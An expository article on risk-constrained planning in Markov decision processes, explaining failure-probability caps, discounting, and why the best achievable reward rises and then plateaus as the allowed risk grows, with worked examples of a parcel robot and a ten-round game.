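# Why reward stops rising when an agent is allowed more risk of failure

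## What does it mean to maximise reward under a cap on failure?

Risk-constrained planning means choosing actions over many steps to earn as much reward as possible on average, while keeping the probability of a disaster under a stated limit. It is part of the theory of sequential decisions under uncertainty, which underlies automated planning, control engineering and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards). Engineers already use such limits. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each trajectory by checking whether the probability of a safe landing exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, equivalent to caps on failure of 9% and 4% (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014, *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application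 to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*).

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose a robot makes twenty trips a day carrying parcels across a yard to a van. On each trip it can go the long way round or cut along the edge of a loading dock, and these two routes are the actions. The state records how many trips remain and whether the robot is intact. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example, the long way always succeeds, while one trip in a hundred along the dock ends in a fall that wrecks the robot. The reward is a number for each step, say 1 for a parcel delivered the long way and 2 for one delivered sooner by the dock. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the present state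 and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given situation, while a randomised policy may choose between actions at random. The reward return of a policy is the expected total reward over an episode, which is one full run (here, one day). If the robot always goes the long way, its reward return is 20. If it always takes the dock, it completes trip number $k$ with probability $0.99^k$, so its reward return is $2(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{20})$, or about 36.1. The probability that it is wrecked by the end of the day is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18.2%.

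Many formulations also discount. They multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that the reward return of a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, earlier rewards count for more, and the total stays finite even if the episode never ends. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain expected total used in the yard example.

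### Failure as a cost

The wrecked robot is in a failure state. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, define failure states as sinks: once the agent enters one, it stays there and earns nothing more. The failure probability of a policy is the chance that it enters a failure state at any time in the episode. Writing $F$ for the set of failure states and $\delta$ for the cap, the capped problem is

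$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_\pi[\,s_t \in F \text{ for some } t\,] \le \delta.$$

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, give two reasons to cap the probability of failure rather than attach a large negative reward to it. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode, where the reward is the plant's yield. They think it inappropriate to include the harm of an explosion in that same number, for instance when human lives are at stake. They also object that although a penalty will generally make the agent avoid failure, the designer who picks the penalty does not know how large a failure probability will remain. With a cap, the designer sets the limit on that probability directly.

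A cap can be impossible to meet. For example, no policy satisfies a cap of 1% if every policy has at least a 3% risk of failure. In that case, Brázdil and colleagues ask for the policy with the least risk and, among equally safe policies, the one with the highest return. The cap above applies to a single starting state, but Geibel and Wysotzki give a stricter version in which the policy must meet the cap from every state in a chosen set.

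A constrained Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward at each step. In the usual definition, given in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximises its reward return while keeping its expected total cost, here called the constraint return, below a threshold. There may be several costs, each with its own threshold. A cap on the probability of failure does not obviously fit this definition, because a probability is not itself a sum of costs over steps.

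It fits once the agent pays a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 at every other step. Since failure ends the episode, the agent can pay at most once. The total cost $C$ is therefore 1 in an episode with a failure and 0 in an episode without one, and its expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 1 \cdot \Pr[\text{failure}] + 0 \cdot \Pr[\text{no failure}] = \Pr[\text{failure}].$$

Geibel and Wysotzki prove this by adding one extra state beyond the failure states and assigning the cost to the move into it, so that the sum is correct even for an episode that begins in a failure state. Ayton and Williams (2018) conclude in *Vulcan* that if failure is terminal, a Markov decision process with a cap on failure is a constrained Markov decision process. General results about constrained processes then apply to failure caps.

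The argument depends on failure being terminal. Ono and colleagues treat systems that can enter a forbidden region, leave it and enter again, and they describe the probability of ever entering as having no additive structure. The expected number of steps in the region does, because it is the sum of the probabilities of being there at each step. By Boole's inequality (the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities), this number is at least the probability of ever entering. Capping it therefore keeps the probability of failure under the same cap, but is somewhat too strict. The excess was small in one of their path-planning problems. Under a cap of 10%, the policy they computed had an expected number of 0.087 and failed in 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs. Under a cap of 0.1%, the two figures were 0.0009 and 0.06%.

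Stopping the count at the first violation also restores the exact equality. Geibel and Wysotzki do this when they control a tank that feeds a distillation column. The level and concentrations in the tank must stay within set intervals, and the simulated episode ends at the first breach, even though a real tank would go on filling. Later breaches need not be counted, because they cannot change whether a breach has occurred.

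### What discounting does to a cap

The cost must also be undiscounted for its expected value to equal the failure probability. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a failure at step $t$ contributes $\gamma^t$ instead of 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37, and a failure at step 300 as 0.049. A policy that is certain to fail at step 300 would satisfy a "5% cap" on discounted cost. As Geibel and Wysotzki note, the expected discounted cost never exceeds the true failure probability.

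If every episode had a 1% chance of ending harmlessly at each step, the discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ would be the probability of failing before that happened. A mission of fixed length has no such random ending, so discounted cost is the wrong measure of its failure risk.

The most common formulation nevertheless discounts costs, with a discount factor strictly below 1, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Wachi, Shen and Sui. This is largely for convenience, because when reward and cost share a discount factor, any weighted sum of the two behaves like an ordinary reward and standard learning methods apply. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that learning may oscillate without settling when the factors differ. Their compromise is to learn with the discounted cost but check the policy against the cap using the undiscounted failure probability. In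 a small grid world with a reward discount of 0.9, this produced the same policy as learning with the undiscounted cost. A plot of reward against a "risk limit" is therefore easy to misread unless it is clear which of the two quantities the axis shows, since reward that levels off at a discounted limit of 0.05 may be levelling off at a much higher probability of failure.

### Limits that are easy to confuse

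Wachi and colleagues set out seven ways to write a safety constraint, and other authors add more. People most often confuse the conditions below, where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $d$, $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are numbers the designer picks.

| Limit on | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le d$ |
| Probability of ever failing | $\Pr[s_t \in F \text{ for some } t] \le \delta$ |
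| Probability that total cost exceeds a line | $\Pr[\sum_t c_t > L] \le \varepsilon$ |
| Probability that payoff falls short of a line | $\Pr[\sum_t r_t < L] \le \varepsilon$ |
| Cost at every single step | $\Pr[c_t \le L] = 1$ for all $t$ |

A limit on expected total cost is a limit on an average. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it scrapes a wall, and the limit is five per day, it may scrape five times every day or fifty times on one day in ten. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to this kind of limit for safety-critical uses because it can allow violations in every run as long as their amount stays under the threshold. The objection applies to the many benchmark tasks in which an agent collects cost step after step and carries on, but not to tasks where the only cost is 1 for a failure that ends the run, because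 the expected cost is then the probability of failure.

To guard against a day with fifty scrapes, the designer can limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. Wachi and colleagues describe the strictest case, in which the total must stay within the threshold with probability 1.

Brázdil and colleagues point out that several works close to theirs define risk as the chance that the payoff falls below a given value. Risk in this sense has little to do with destruction. If the value is 25 in the yard example, the robot that always goes the long way never breaks, but it earns exactly 20 and so misses the value every day. The robot that always takes the dock misses it only if it falls within the first thirteen trips, which happens about 12% of the time. By this measure, the robot that never breaks is the riskier one. Variance is also a poor guide to the risk of destruction.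 Geibel and Wysotzki found in their grid world that a policy heading for the failure states as fast as possible had no higher variance of return than one heading for the goal as fast as possible.

Limits on every step suit hardware that one breach can ruin. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a bound on the torque in a robot's joints, which must hold at each moment and not just on average. It is a mistake for a designer to set a small permitted probability of failure per step and treat it as a cap on the whole episode. A 1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a 63% chance of at least one failure.

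### Where the problem comes from

Charnes and Cooper introduced the idea of requiring a condition to hold with a given probability in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), where they used it for industrial planning. It was first applied to sequential decisions in water management. Askew (1974), in *Chance‐constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, looked for operating policies that limit the probability that a water resource system fails. Three years later, Rossman studied rules for releasing water from reservoirs under a reliability constraint. Ayton and Williams cite Rossman for the capped problem, as do Brázdil and colleagues, but this credit is slightly inaccurate. According to Ono and colleagues, Rossman limited the expected number of failures, and also pointed out that a limit on their probability lacks the additive form that the available methods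 needed.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* supplied the general theory for costs that add up. According to Kushwaha and colleagues' summary, the book shows that a finite constrained problem has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to randomise. In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki joined the two lines of work. They defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, showed that this probability is an expected total cost, and gave a learning algorithm that needs no model of the process in advance.

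### The reward curve

All of this concerns one cap at a time. To see what a looser cap is worth, solve the problem again for each value of $\delta$ and record the best reward return:

$$v(\delta) = \max\{\, J(\pi) : \Pr_\pi[\text{failure}] \le \delta \,\}.$$

This function is the reward curve. It starts at the smallest failure probability any policy can achieve, since no policy satisfies a lower cap, and ends at $\delta = 1$, where the cap excludes no policies.

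The best achievable reward usually rises at first as the cap loosens, with each further unit of permitted risk adding no more reward than the one before. At some cap, called the saturation point, it reaches the highest reward any policy can achieve and stays there. The cap binds below this point, meaning that loosening it would raise the best reward, and is slack above it.

We can work out the curve for the robot in the yard by hand. With a cap of zero, the robot must take the long way every time, so $v(0) = 20$. A cap of 10% allows about ten trips along the dock. The robot does best to save these for the end of the day, when a fall loses the fewest remaining parcels, and its reward rises to about 29. At 18.2%, it can take the dock on every trip and earn 36.1. No policy earns more than that, so raising the cap to 20% or even 90% doesn't increase the reward.

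## Why does the best reward rise with the cap and then stop?

The yard robot's reward curve flattens only when the robot has no riskier way to spend the day. In other problems, the curve flattens while riskier policies are still available, because those policies earn less reward. A ten-round game shows this and is small enough to solve by hand.

In each round the agent plays either slow or fast. Slow earns 1 and never fails. Fast earns 2 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it earns nothing for that round and the episode ends in failure. Rewards are not discounted.

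### The ten-round game

The agent learns nothing during play except that it has not yet failed, so a deterministic policy is a list of ten choices. Suppose a list has a fast round directly before a slow one. An agent that reaches this pair earns $0.9 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.7$ from it on average. If it plays the slow round first, it earns $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, because it collects the certain reward before it runs the risk. It survives the pair with probability 0.9 in either order, so swapping the rounds doesn't affect the failure probability or the expected reward from later rounds. Repeated swaps move all the fast rounds to the end, which eliminates most of the 1,024 possible lists.

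Every list with $k$ fast rounds therefore has the same failure probability, $1 - 0.9^k$, and in the best of them, the last $k$ rounds are fast. With five fast rounds, the agent fails 41.0% of the time, but its reward return is 12.37 if those rounds come last and only 10.32 if they come first.

To get the return for general $k$, note that the slow rounds at the start earn $10 - k$ for certain. The $j$-th fast round then pays 2 if the agent survives all $j$ of them, which has probability $0.9^j$. The total is

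$$R_k = 10 - k + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k} 0.9^j = 10 - k + 18\,(1 - 0.9^k).$$

One more fast round changes the return by $-1 + 1.8 \times 0.9^k$ and adds $0.1 \times 0.9^k$ to the failure probability. The ratio of the two, $18 - 10/0.9^k$, is the extra reward per unit of extra risk, shown in the last column.

| Fast rounds at the end ($k$) | Failure probability | Reward return | Slope to the next row ($k+1$) |
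|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 10.80 | 6.89 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 11.42 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 11.88 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 12.19 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 12.37 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 12.43 | −0.82 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 12.39 | −2.91 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 11.72 | (no more rounds) |

The slope turns negative at $k = 6$. Suppose an agent has seven rounds left and already plans to play the last six fast. Playing this round fast too would raise its average earnings for the round from 1 to 1.8, a gain of 0.8. But it would also add a 0.1 chance of losing the 8.43 that the last six rounds are worth, an average loss of 0.84, which is more than the gain. With six rounds left, the remaining five are worth only 7.37, so the average loss is 0.74 and playing fast still increases the total reward.

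Even with no cap, the best policy plays four rounds slow and six fast, and fails 46.9% of the time. So an agent allowed to fail 60% of the time should play the same way.

The risk levels in the table have gaps between them. Three fast rounds use 27.1% and four use 34.4%, so under a cap of 30% a deterministic agent can take at most three. A randomised agent can earn more, and its reward curve has a simple shape in every problem of this kind.

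### Never falling, never bending upwards

Every policy that satisfies a cap also satisfies any looser cap, so the best policy under the looser cap is at least as good. Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the same is true for any number of constraints. This result holds for any fixed set of policies, such as deterministic ones or those a particular neural network can represent. The fall from 12.43 to 12.39 in the table does not contradict this, because that column lists the returns of particular policies. Under a cap of 52.2% the agent can still play six fast rounds, so the reward curve stays at 12.43.

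The curve is also concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the best policies under caps $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Before the episode begins, the agent draws lots, choosing $\pi_2$ with probability $w$ and $\pi_1$ otherwise, and follows the chosen policy to the end. Its failure probability is the weighted average of the two failure probabilities, so it is at most $(1-w)\delta_1 + w\delta_2$. Its reward return is the weighted average of the two returns. The best policy under the intermediate cap must do at least as well as this lottery:

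$$v\big((1-w)\delta_1 + w\delta_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-w)\,v(\delta_1) + w\,v(\delta_2).$$

This is why the reward curve never gets steeper as the cap loosens.

In the ten-round game with a cap of 30%, the agent can play four fast rounds with probability 0.398 and three otherwise. It then fails exactly 30% of the time and earns 12.00, compared with 11.88 for the best deterministic policy. The cap holds on average over this random choice, but the agent's failure probability is 34.4% once four fast rounds have been selected.

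The draw happens before the first step, and the agent must remember the result. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that concavity holds without this memory for discounted problems, including those with continuous states and actions. They show that some policy that chooses actions at random, based only on the current state, has the same returns as the lottery.

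Finding that policy takes some care, since averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their returns. For example, an agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the policies "always slow" and "always fast". If it tosses the coin once, at the start, it fails 32.6% of the time and earns 10.86. If it tosses the coin again in every round, it fails 40.1% of the time and earns 11.24.

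To match the single toss, the agent must play fast in each round with the probability that a survivor of the single-toss scheme would be playing fast. This probability is 0.5 in the first round. By the second round, a tenth of the fast players have failed, so it is $0.45/0.95$, or 0.474. By the tenth round it is 0.279. The calculation requires only the probability of being in each situation and taking each action, and the problem is linear in those probabilities.

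### The linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to equations and inequalities that are also weighted sums. For the capped problem, let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in state $s$, has not failed, and takes action $a$. Summed over steps, these numbers give the expected number of visits to each state and action, which is the occupation measure of the policy. Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the transition probabilities and $r(s,a)$ for the average reward of a step. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, the program is

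$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{t,s,a} \gamma^t\, r(s,a)\, x_t(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_0(s,a) = \mu(s), \qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_t(s,a),$$

$$\sum_{t,s,a} P(F \mid s,a)\, x_t(s,a) \le \delta,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ run over the states outside the failure set $F$. The first two conditions say that probability flows correctly, so that the chance of being in a state equals the chance of arriving there. The third is the cap, with the failure probability written as an expected total cost. The factor $\gamma^t$ appears only in the objective, so rewards may carry a discount while the risk stays undiscounted.

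The ten-round game has one state per round and two actions, so there are twenty unknowns, which are the chances of playing slow and of playing fast in each round. The chance of still being in play next round is the chance of playing slow now plus 0.9 times the chance of playing fast now.

Every policy gives numbers $x$ that satisfy the flow conditions. In the other direction, any solution yields a policy through the rule used above for the coin:

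$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{x_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x_t(s,a')}.$$

The agent may do anything in states it never reaches. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) set out this equivalence for discounted problems in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, taking it from Altman's book. Their version needs only one number per state and action, because it adds up the discounted visits over all time. Problems with neither discounting nor a time limit need a different program. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) covers an agent that must reach a goal while keeping its probability of entering an inescapable unsafe set under a limit. It turns this into a finite constrained problem with a long-run average reward.

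The program also explains why the reward curve is piecewise linear. Without the cap, its solutions form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each solution can be plotted as a point, with its failure probability on the horizontal axis and its reward return on the vertical axis. Both quantities are weighted sums of the $x_t(s,a)$, so the points fill a polygon whose corners also come from deterministic policies. The reward curve follows the upper boundary of this polygon from its left end to its highest point and is horizontal from there on. In the ten-round game, the points for all 1,024 lists lie inside or on the polygon, and the rising part of the curve joins the points for $k = 0$ to $6$.

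Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) find in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, for discounted returns, neighbouring corners of the trade-off surface belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state, except in coincidental cases of probability zero. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a similar result for long-run averages in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. An agent can therefore reach any point on the edge between two such corners by randomising in only one state.

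In the game, the policies with three and four fast rounds differ only in what the agent does with four rounds left. If it plays fast in that round with probability $q$ and always plays fast in the last three, it fails with probability $0.271 + 0.0729\,q$. Setting $q = 0.398$ gives a 30% chance of failure and a return of 12.00, the same as the lottery at the start.

With infinitely many states or actions, the region of achievable points may have a curved edge. The curve of best reward against the cap is still concave, as Paternain and colleagues proved, but it may bend smoothly instead of turning at corners.

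### Where the plateau begins

Let $v_{\max}$ be the highest reward return of any policy when there is no cap. Several policies may reach it. The saturation point is the lowest failure probability among them:

$$\delta^* = \min\{\, \Pr_\pi[\text{failure}] : J(\pi) = v_{\max} \,\}.$$

This minimum exists in a finite problem because the optimal solutions of the linear program without a cap form a face of the polytope, and the failure probability is lowest at a corner of that face.

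The word "lowest" matters when several policies tie for the best return. Suppose an agent that survives all ten rounds may press a button that wrecks it. Pressing the button doesn't reduce its return, because it has nothing left to earn. A policy that plays six fast rounds and presses the button if it survives all ten is therefore optimal without a cap, but it always fails. Someone who solved the problem without a cap and got this policy would put the start of the plateau at 100% instead of 46.9%.

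Above the saturation point the curve is flat, since the safest of the uncapped optima satisfies every such cap and no policy earns more. Below it, the curve rises strictly. To prove this, take two achievable caps with $\delta < \delta' \le \delta^*$. No policy that satisfies the cap $\delta$ earns $v_{\max}$, because $\delta^*$ is the lowest failure probability at which any policy does, so $v(\delta) < v_{\max}$. Now mix the best policy under $\delta$ with the safest uncapped optimum, giving the latter the weight $w = (\delta' - \delta)/(\delta^* - \delta)$. The mixture fails with probability at most $(1-w)\delta + w\delta^* = \delta'$, so it satisfies the looser cap. Its return gives

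$$v(\delta') \;\ge\; v(\delta) + \frac{\delta' - \delta}{\delta^* - \delta}\,\big(v_{\max} - v(\delta)\big) \;>\; v(\delta).$$

If an agent may randomise, its best achievable reward therefore cannot level off and then rise again as the cap is loosened. A measured curve that does this must have some other cause, such as a ban on randomising or a fault in the algorithm.

The curve is flat from the start if the safest policy is also the most rewarding, and it keeps rising until the cap reaches 100% if every policy that earns $v_{\max}$ is certain to fail.

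Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if no uncapped optimum satisfies the cap, then every optimal policy under the cap reaches it exactly. The proof uses a similar mixture. If a policy's risk were below the cap, mixing in a small enough share of an uncapped optimum would raise its return and keep its risk within the cap, so the policy could not have been optimal. Their theorem concerns discounted costs in finite problems, but the proof uses only mixing and linearity, so it also applies to a cap on failure.

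Using the whole cap does not guarantee the best reward. The agent that plays its first five rounds fast uses all of a 41.0% cap and earns 10.32, only slightly more than it could earn with no risk. Fan and colleagues note that their theorem compares all stationary policies, including randomised ones. Its conclusion applies to a neural network policy only if the network can represent a policy that earns the best reward possible under the cap.

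### The multiplier as a slope

Instead of imposing a cap, one can charge the agent a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of failure probability and let it maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda \Pr_\pi[\text{failure}].$$

For each $\lambda \ge 0$, let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value any policy can reach for its reward return minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times its risk of failure. A policy that satisfies the cap $\delta$ has a penalty of at most $\lambda\delta$, so its reward return is at most $g(\lambda) + \lambda\delta$. The best reward return under the cap, $v(\delta)$, therefore satisfies $v(\delta) \le g(\lambda) + \lambda\delta$ for every $\delta$. Each $\lambda$ gives a straight line of slope $\lambda$ that lies on or above the whole reward curve.

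For any cap in a finite problem that some policy can satisfy, at least one price makes the line touch the curve at that cap. That price is the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues prove that such prices exist in their more general setting as well, provided that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Since the line touches the curve at $\delta$ and lies on or above it everywhere else,

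$$v(\delta') \;\le\; v(\delta) + \lambda\,(\delta' - \delta) \quad \text{for every cap } \delta'.$$

*Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) contains a short proof of this inequality for several constraints at once. Along a straight segment of the curve, the only line that touches the curve without crossing it is the one that contains the segment, so the multiplier equals the segment's slope. At a corner, any value between the slopes on the two sides is a valid multiplier. In the ten-round game with a cap of 30%, the multiplier is 4.28, so allowing one more percentage point of risk raises the best return by about 0.043. The curve has a corner at a cap of exactly 34.4%, where every value from 2.76 to 4.28 is a valid multiplier.

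The inequality is useful because solving the problem at one cap gives an upper bound on the best return at any other cap. Tercan and Ozay recommend using it this way, since standard solvers return the multipliers along with the optimum. An example in Rawat (2026), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows how tight the bound can be. A factory maximises profit under a cap on its expected discounted carbon emissions, and can run on dirty or clean energy. The linear program has 144 unknowns. With a cap of 31.35, which is 30% of the factory's unconstrained emissions, the best return is 186.4 and the multiplier is 1.20. The optimal policy randomises between dirty and clean energy in only one state.

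Extending the line of slope 1.20 to the unconstrained emissions, about 104.5, gives a return of 274.2, close to the true unconstrained optimum of 273.0. The curve must therefore be almost straight between these caps and then stop rising abruptly. The same extrapolation is less accurate in the ten-round game, where the slope falls gradually. From a cap of 30%, it predicts 12.72 at the saturation point, where the true value is 12.43.

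Concavity also bounds the multiplier. At a given cap, the multiplier is at most the average slope from the safest policy to that cap, and at least the average slope from that cap to the saturation point. At a 30% cap in the game, these bounds are 6.67 and 2.56, and the true multiplier is 4.28.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) uses a cruder version of the upper limit. Its losses lie between 0 and 1, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1 divided by the gap between the budget and the lowest achievable cost. The paper also reports how multipliers change with the budget in two simulated control problems. In each, a supervisor observes the conditions, chooses one controller from a fixed set and runs it for the whole episode. The supervisor aims to minimise a loss, so the curve falls instead of rising, and the budget limits an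 average cost instead of a probability of failure. The same argument applies because both quantities are averages over the supervisor's choices.

For a quadrotor drone, the cap limits how far it overshoots. The most cautious choice of controllers overshoots by 0.44 cm on average, and the choice with the lowest loss by about 2.0 cm, so the cap matters only between these two values. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 cm lowered the best achievable loss from 0.292 to 0.116, while the multiplier fell from 6.04 to 0.11. In the second problem, a building, the cap limits the occupants' discomfort. It stops binding at about 34.9 kelvin-hours per day, and the multiplier fell only from 0.34 to 0.10 as the cap rose from 2 to 30. The quadrotor's curve of loss against the cap is steep at first and almost flat by the end, while the building's bends much more gently.

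### A slack cap has price zero

On the plateau the slope is zero, and so is the multiplier. More generally, an optimal policy and its multiplier always satisfy

$$\lambda\,\big(\delta - \Pr_\pi[\text{failure}]\big) = 0,$$

a condition known as complementary slackness. If the policy leaves part of the cap unused, the price must be zero. If the price is positive, the policy must use the whole cap.

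Zadorojniy and Shwartz state that if an optimal policy satisfies a constraint with room to spare, it is still optimal when the constraint is dropped. In the game with a cap of 60%, the best policy fails 46.9% of the time, so removing the cap would not allow a better one. Pandit and colleagues' algorithm applies the same principle in every round. It gives the cost zero weight if the estimated cost is within the budget, and otherwise the smallest weight that brings the estimate back to the budget.

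Dropping a slack constraint is safe if one keeps the current policy, but solving again without the constraint is less safe because the solver may return a policy with the same reward and more risk, like the one that presses the button.

At the saturation point, the optimal policy uses the whole cap even though loosening the cap would add no reward. In the ten-round game, the curve has a corner there, so every value from 0 to 1.06 is a valid multiplier. A solver can therefore correctly report a positive multiplier at this cap, but it describes only the reward that would be lost by tightening the cap.

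### Small changes in the cap or the model

The best reward changes continuously as the cap moves, but the best policy may change abruptly. Zadorojniy and Shwartz looked for conditions under which a small change in the constraints requires only a small change in the policy. Their main result is about changing the action probabilities of a policy that is optimal for its constraints. If the change adds no action in a state where the original policy never took it, the new policy is optimal for the constraint values it now meets exactly.

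With a single constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. Changing the probability in that state therefore produces optimal policies for a range of caps. When the cap in the ten-round game rises from 30% to 31%, the agent only has to raise its probability of playing fast with four rounds left from 0.398 to 0.535. Once the cap passes 34.4%, the agent always plays fast in that state and begins to randomise with five rounds left.

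The condition about new actions is essential. If we take the policy with three fast rounds at the end and add a tiny probability of playing fast in the first round, the risk rises slightly but the return falls, however close the new policy is to the old one. A fast first round gains 0.8 on average but risks the 10.88 that the other nine rounds are worth. The same extra risk would have raised the return if the agent had taken it with four rounds left.

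*Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) analyses how optimal randomised policies change with the bound on a discounted cost, and uses the results to derive a better algorithm for finding optimal policies that eventually follow a fixed deterministic rule.

In practice the transition probabilities and rewards are estimates, so it matters whether small errors in them distort the curve. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, used a general linear program to analyse how optimal values and policies respond to small changes in the transition probabilities and costs, and gave conditions under which the optimal value is continuous in the discount factor. They also proved that in discounted problems the optimal value over a finite horizon approaches the infinite-horizon value as the horizon lengthens. A curve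 computed for a long mission is therefore a reasonable guide to a still longer one if later rewards and costs are discounted. The result does not cover an undiscounted cap on failure, where risk can keep accumulating for as long as the mission lasts.

A tiny change in rewards can move the saturation point a long way, even though the best reward is continuous. Suppose pressing the button after round ten earns 0.001 instead of nothing. The reward curve rises by at most 0.001, which no experiment would detect. But the only optimal policy without a cap now presses the button and always fails, so the saturation point jumps from 46.9% to 100%. When rewards are estimates, the smallest cap at which the best reward comes within a stated tolerance of its maximum is more informative than the exact saturation point.

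## What decides how much risk is worth taking?

The saturation point is 46.9% in the ten-round game, but in other problems it can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In a simulated navigation task in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), for example, a robot with no risk limit had a contact rate of 0.307, so a risk budget above that would not have improved its route. To find the saturation point of a problem, we can check at each of the agent's decisions whether the riskier action raises the total reward.

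### A test for one risky action

Suppose a risky action earns $g$ more on average than a safe one, adds $p$ to the chance of failure, and leads to the same situation if the agent survives. Let $W$ be the most that the agent can expect to earn from that situation onwards. Failure destroys $W$, so the risky action pays only if

$$g > pW.$$

In the ten-round game, the agent hurries only when $0.8 > 0.1\,W$, where $W$ is the value of the rounds still to come. This means $W$ must be less than 8, which is true in the last six rounds. Because $W$ depends on how the agent will act later, it has to be calculated backwards from the last decision.

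The two actions may also lead to different situations. Write $W_r$ and $W_s$ for the value of what follows if the agent survives the risky and the safe action, and $p_r$ for the failure chance of the risky one. The test becomes

$$g + (1-p_r)(W_r - W_s) > p\,W_s.$$

A rover may earn nothing while it crosses a steep ridge, yet the crossing pays if the ground beyond it is rich enough.

How much the safe action earns has a large effect on the saturation point. Let a slow round earn $s$ instead of 1. If the agent plans to play all of the $k$ remaining rounds fast, they are worth $18(1 - 0.9^k)$, and the test simplifies to

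$$1.8 \times 0.9^k > s.$$

The table applies this to a game of 100 rounds.

| Reward for a slow round ($s$) | Fast rounds at the end | Saturation point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.99997 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.469 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.190 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

If being cautious brings no reward, the agent hurries in every round and almost always fails. Reward plateaus at an allowed failure risk of zero when being cautious brings as much reward as hurrying, so allowing more risk doesn't increase it.

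### How much future is at stake

Lengthening the original game from 10 rounds to 100 does not change its saturation point. The value of the remaining rounds depends only on how many there are, so the agent still hurries only in the last six and still fails 46.9% of the time. Hurrying in the first round would risk about 101 units of future reward to gain 0.8. Risk still adds 2.43 units in total, but this is now 2.4% of what a perfectly safe agent earns instead of 24%. Shortening the game below six rounds lowers the saturation point, to 27.1% with three rounds, because the agent has fewer rounds in which to hurry.

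Discounting makes future rewards count for less, so it encourages risk. Suppose the game has no last round and the agent discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round. Playing slow forever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a fast round is worth playing when $0.8 > 0.1\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which holds when $\gamma$ is below 8/9. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent never plays fast, so the saturation point is zero. At $\gamma = 0.88$ it always plays fast and is certain to fail eventually, so the saturation point is one. The saturation point can therefore depend heavily on small changes in $\gamma$, which designers often choose for convenience.

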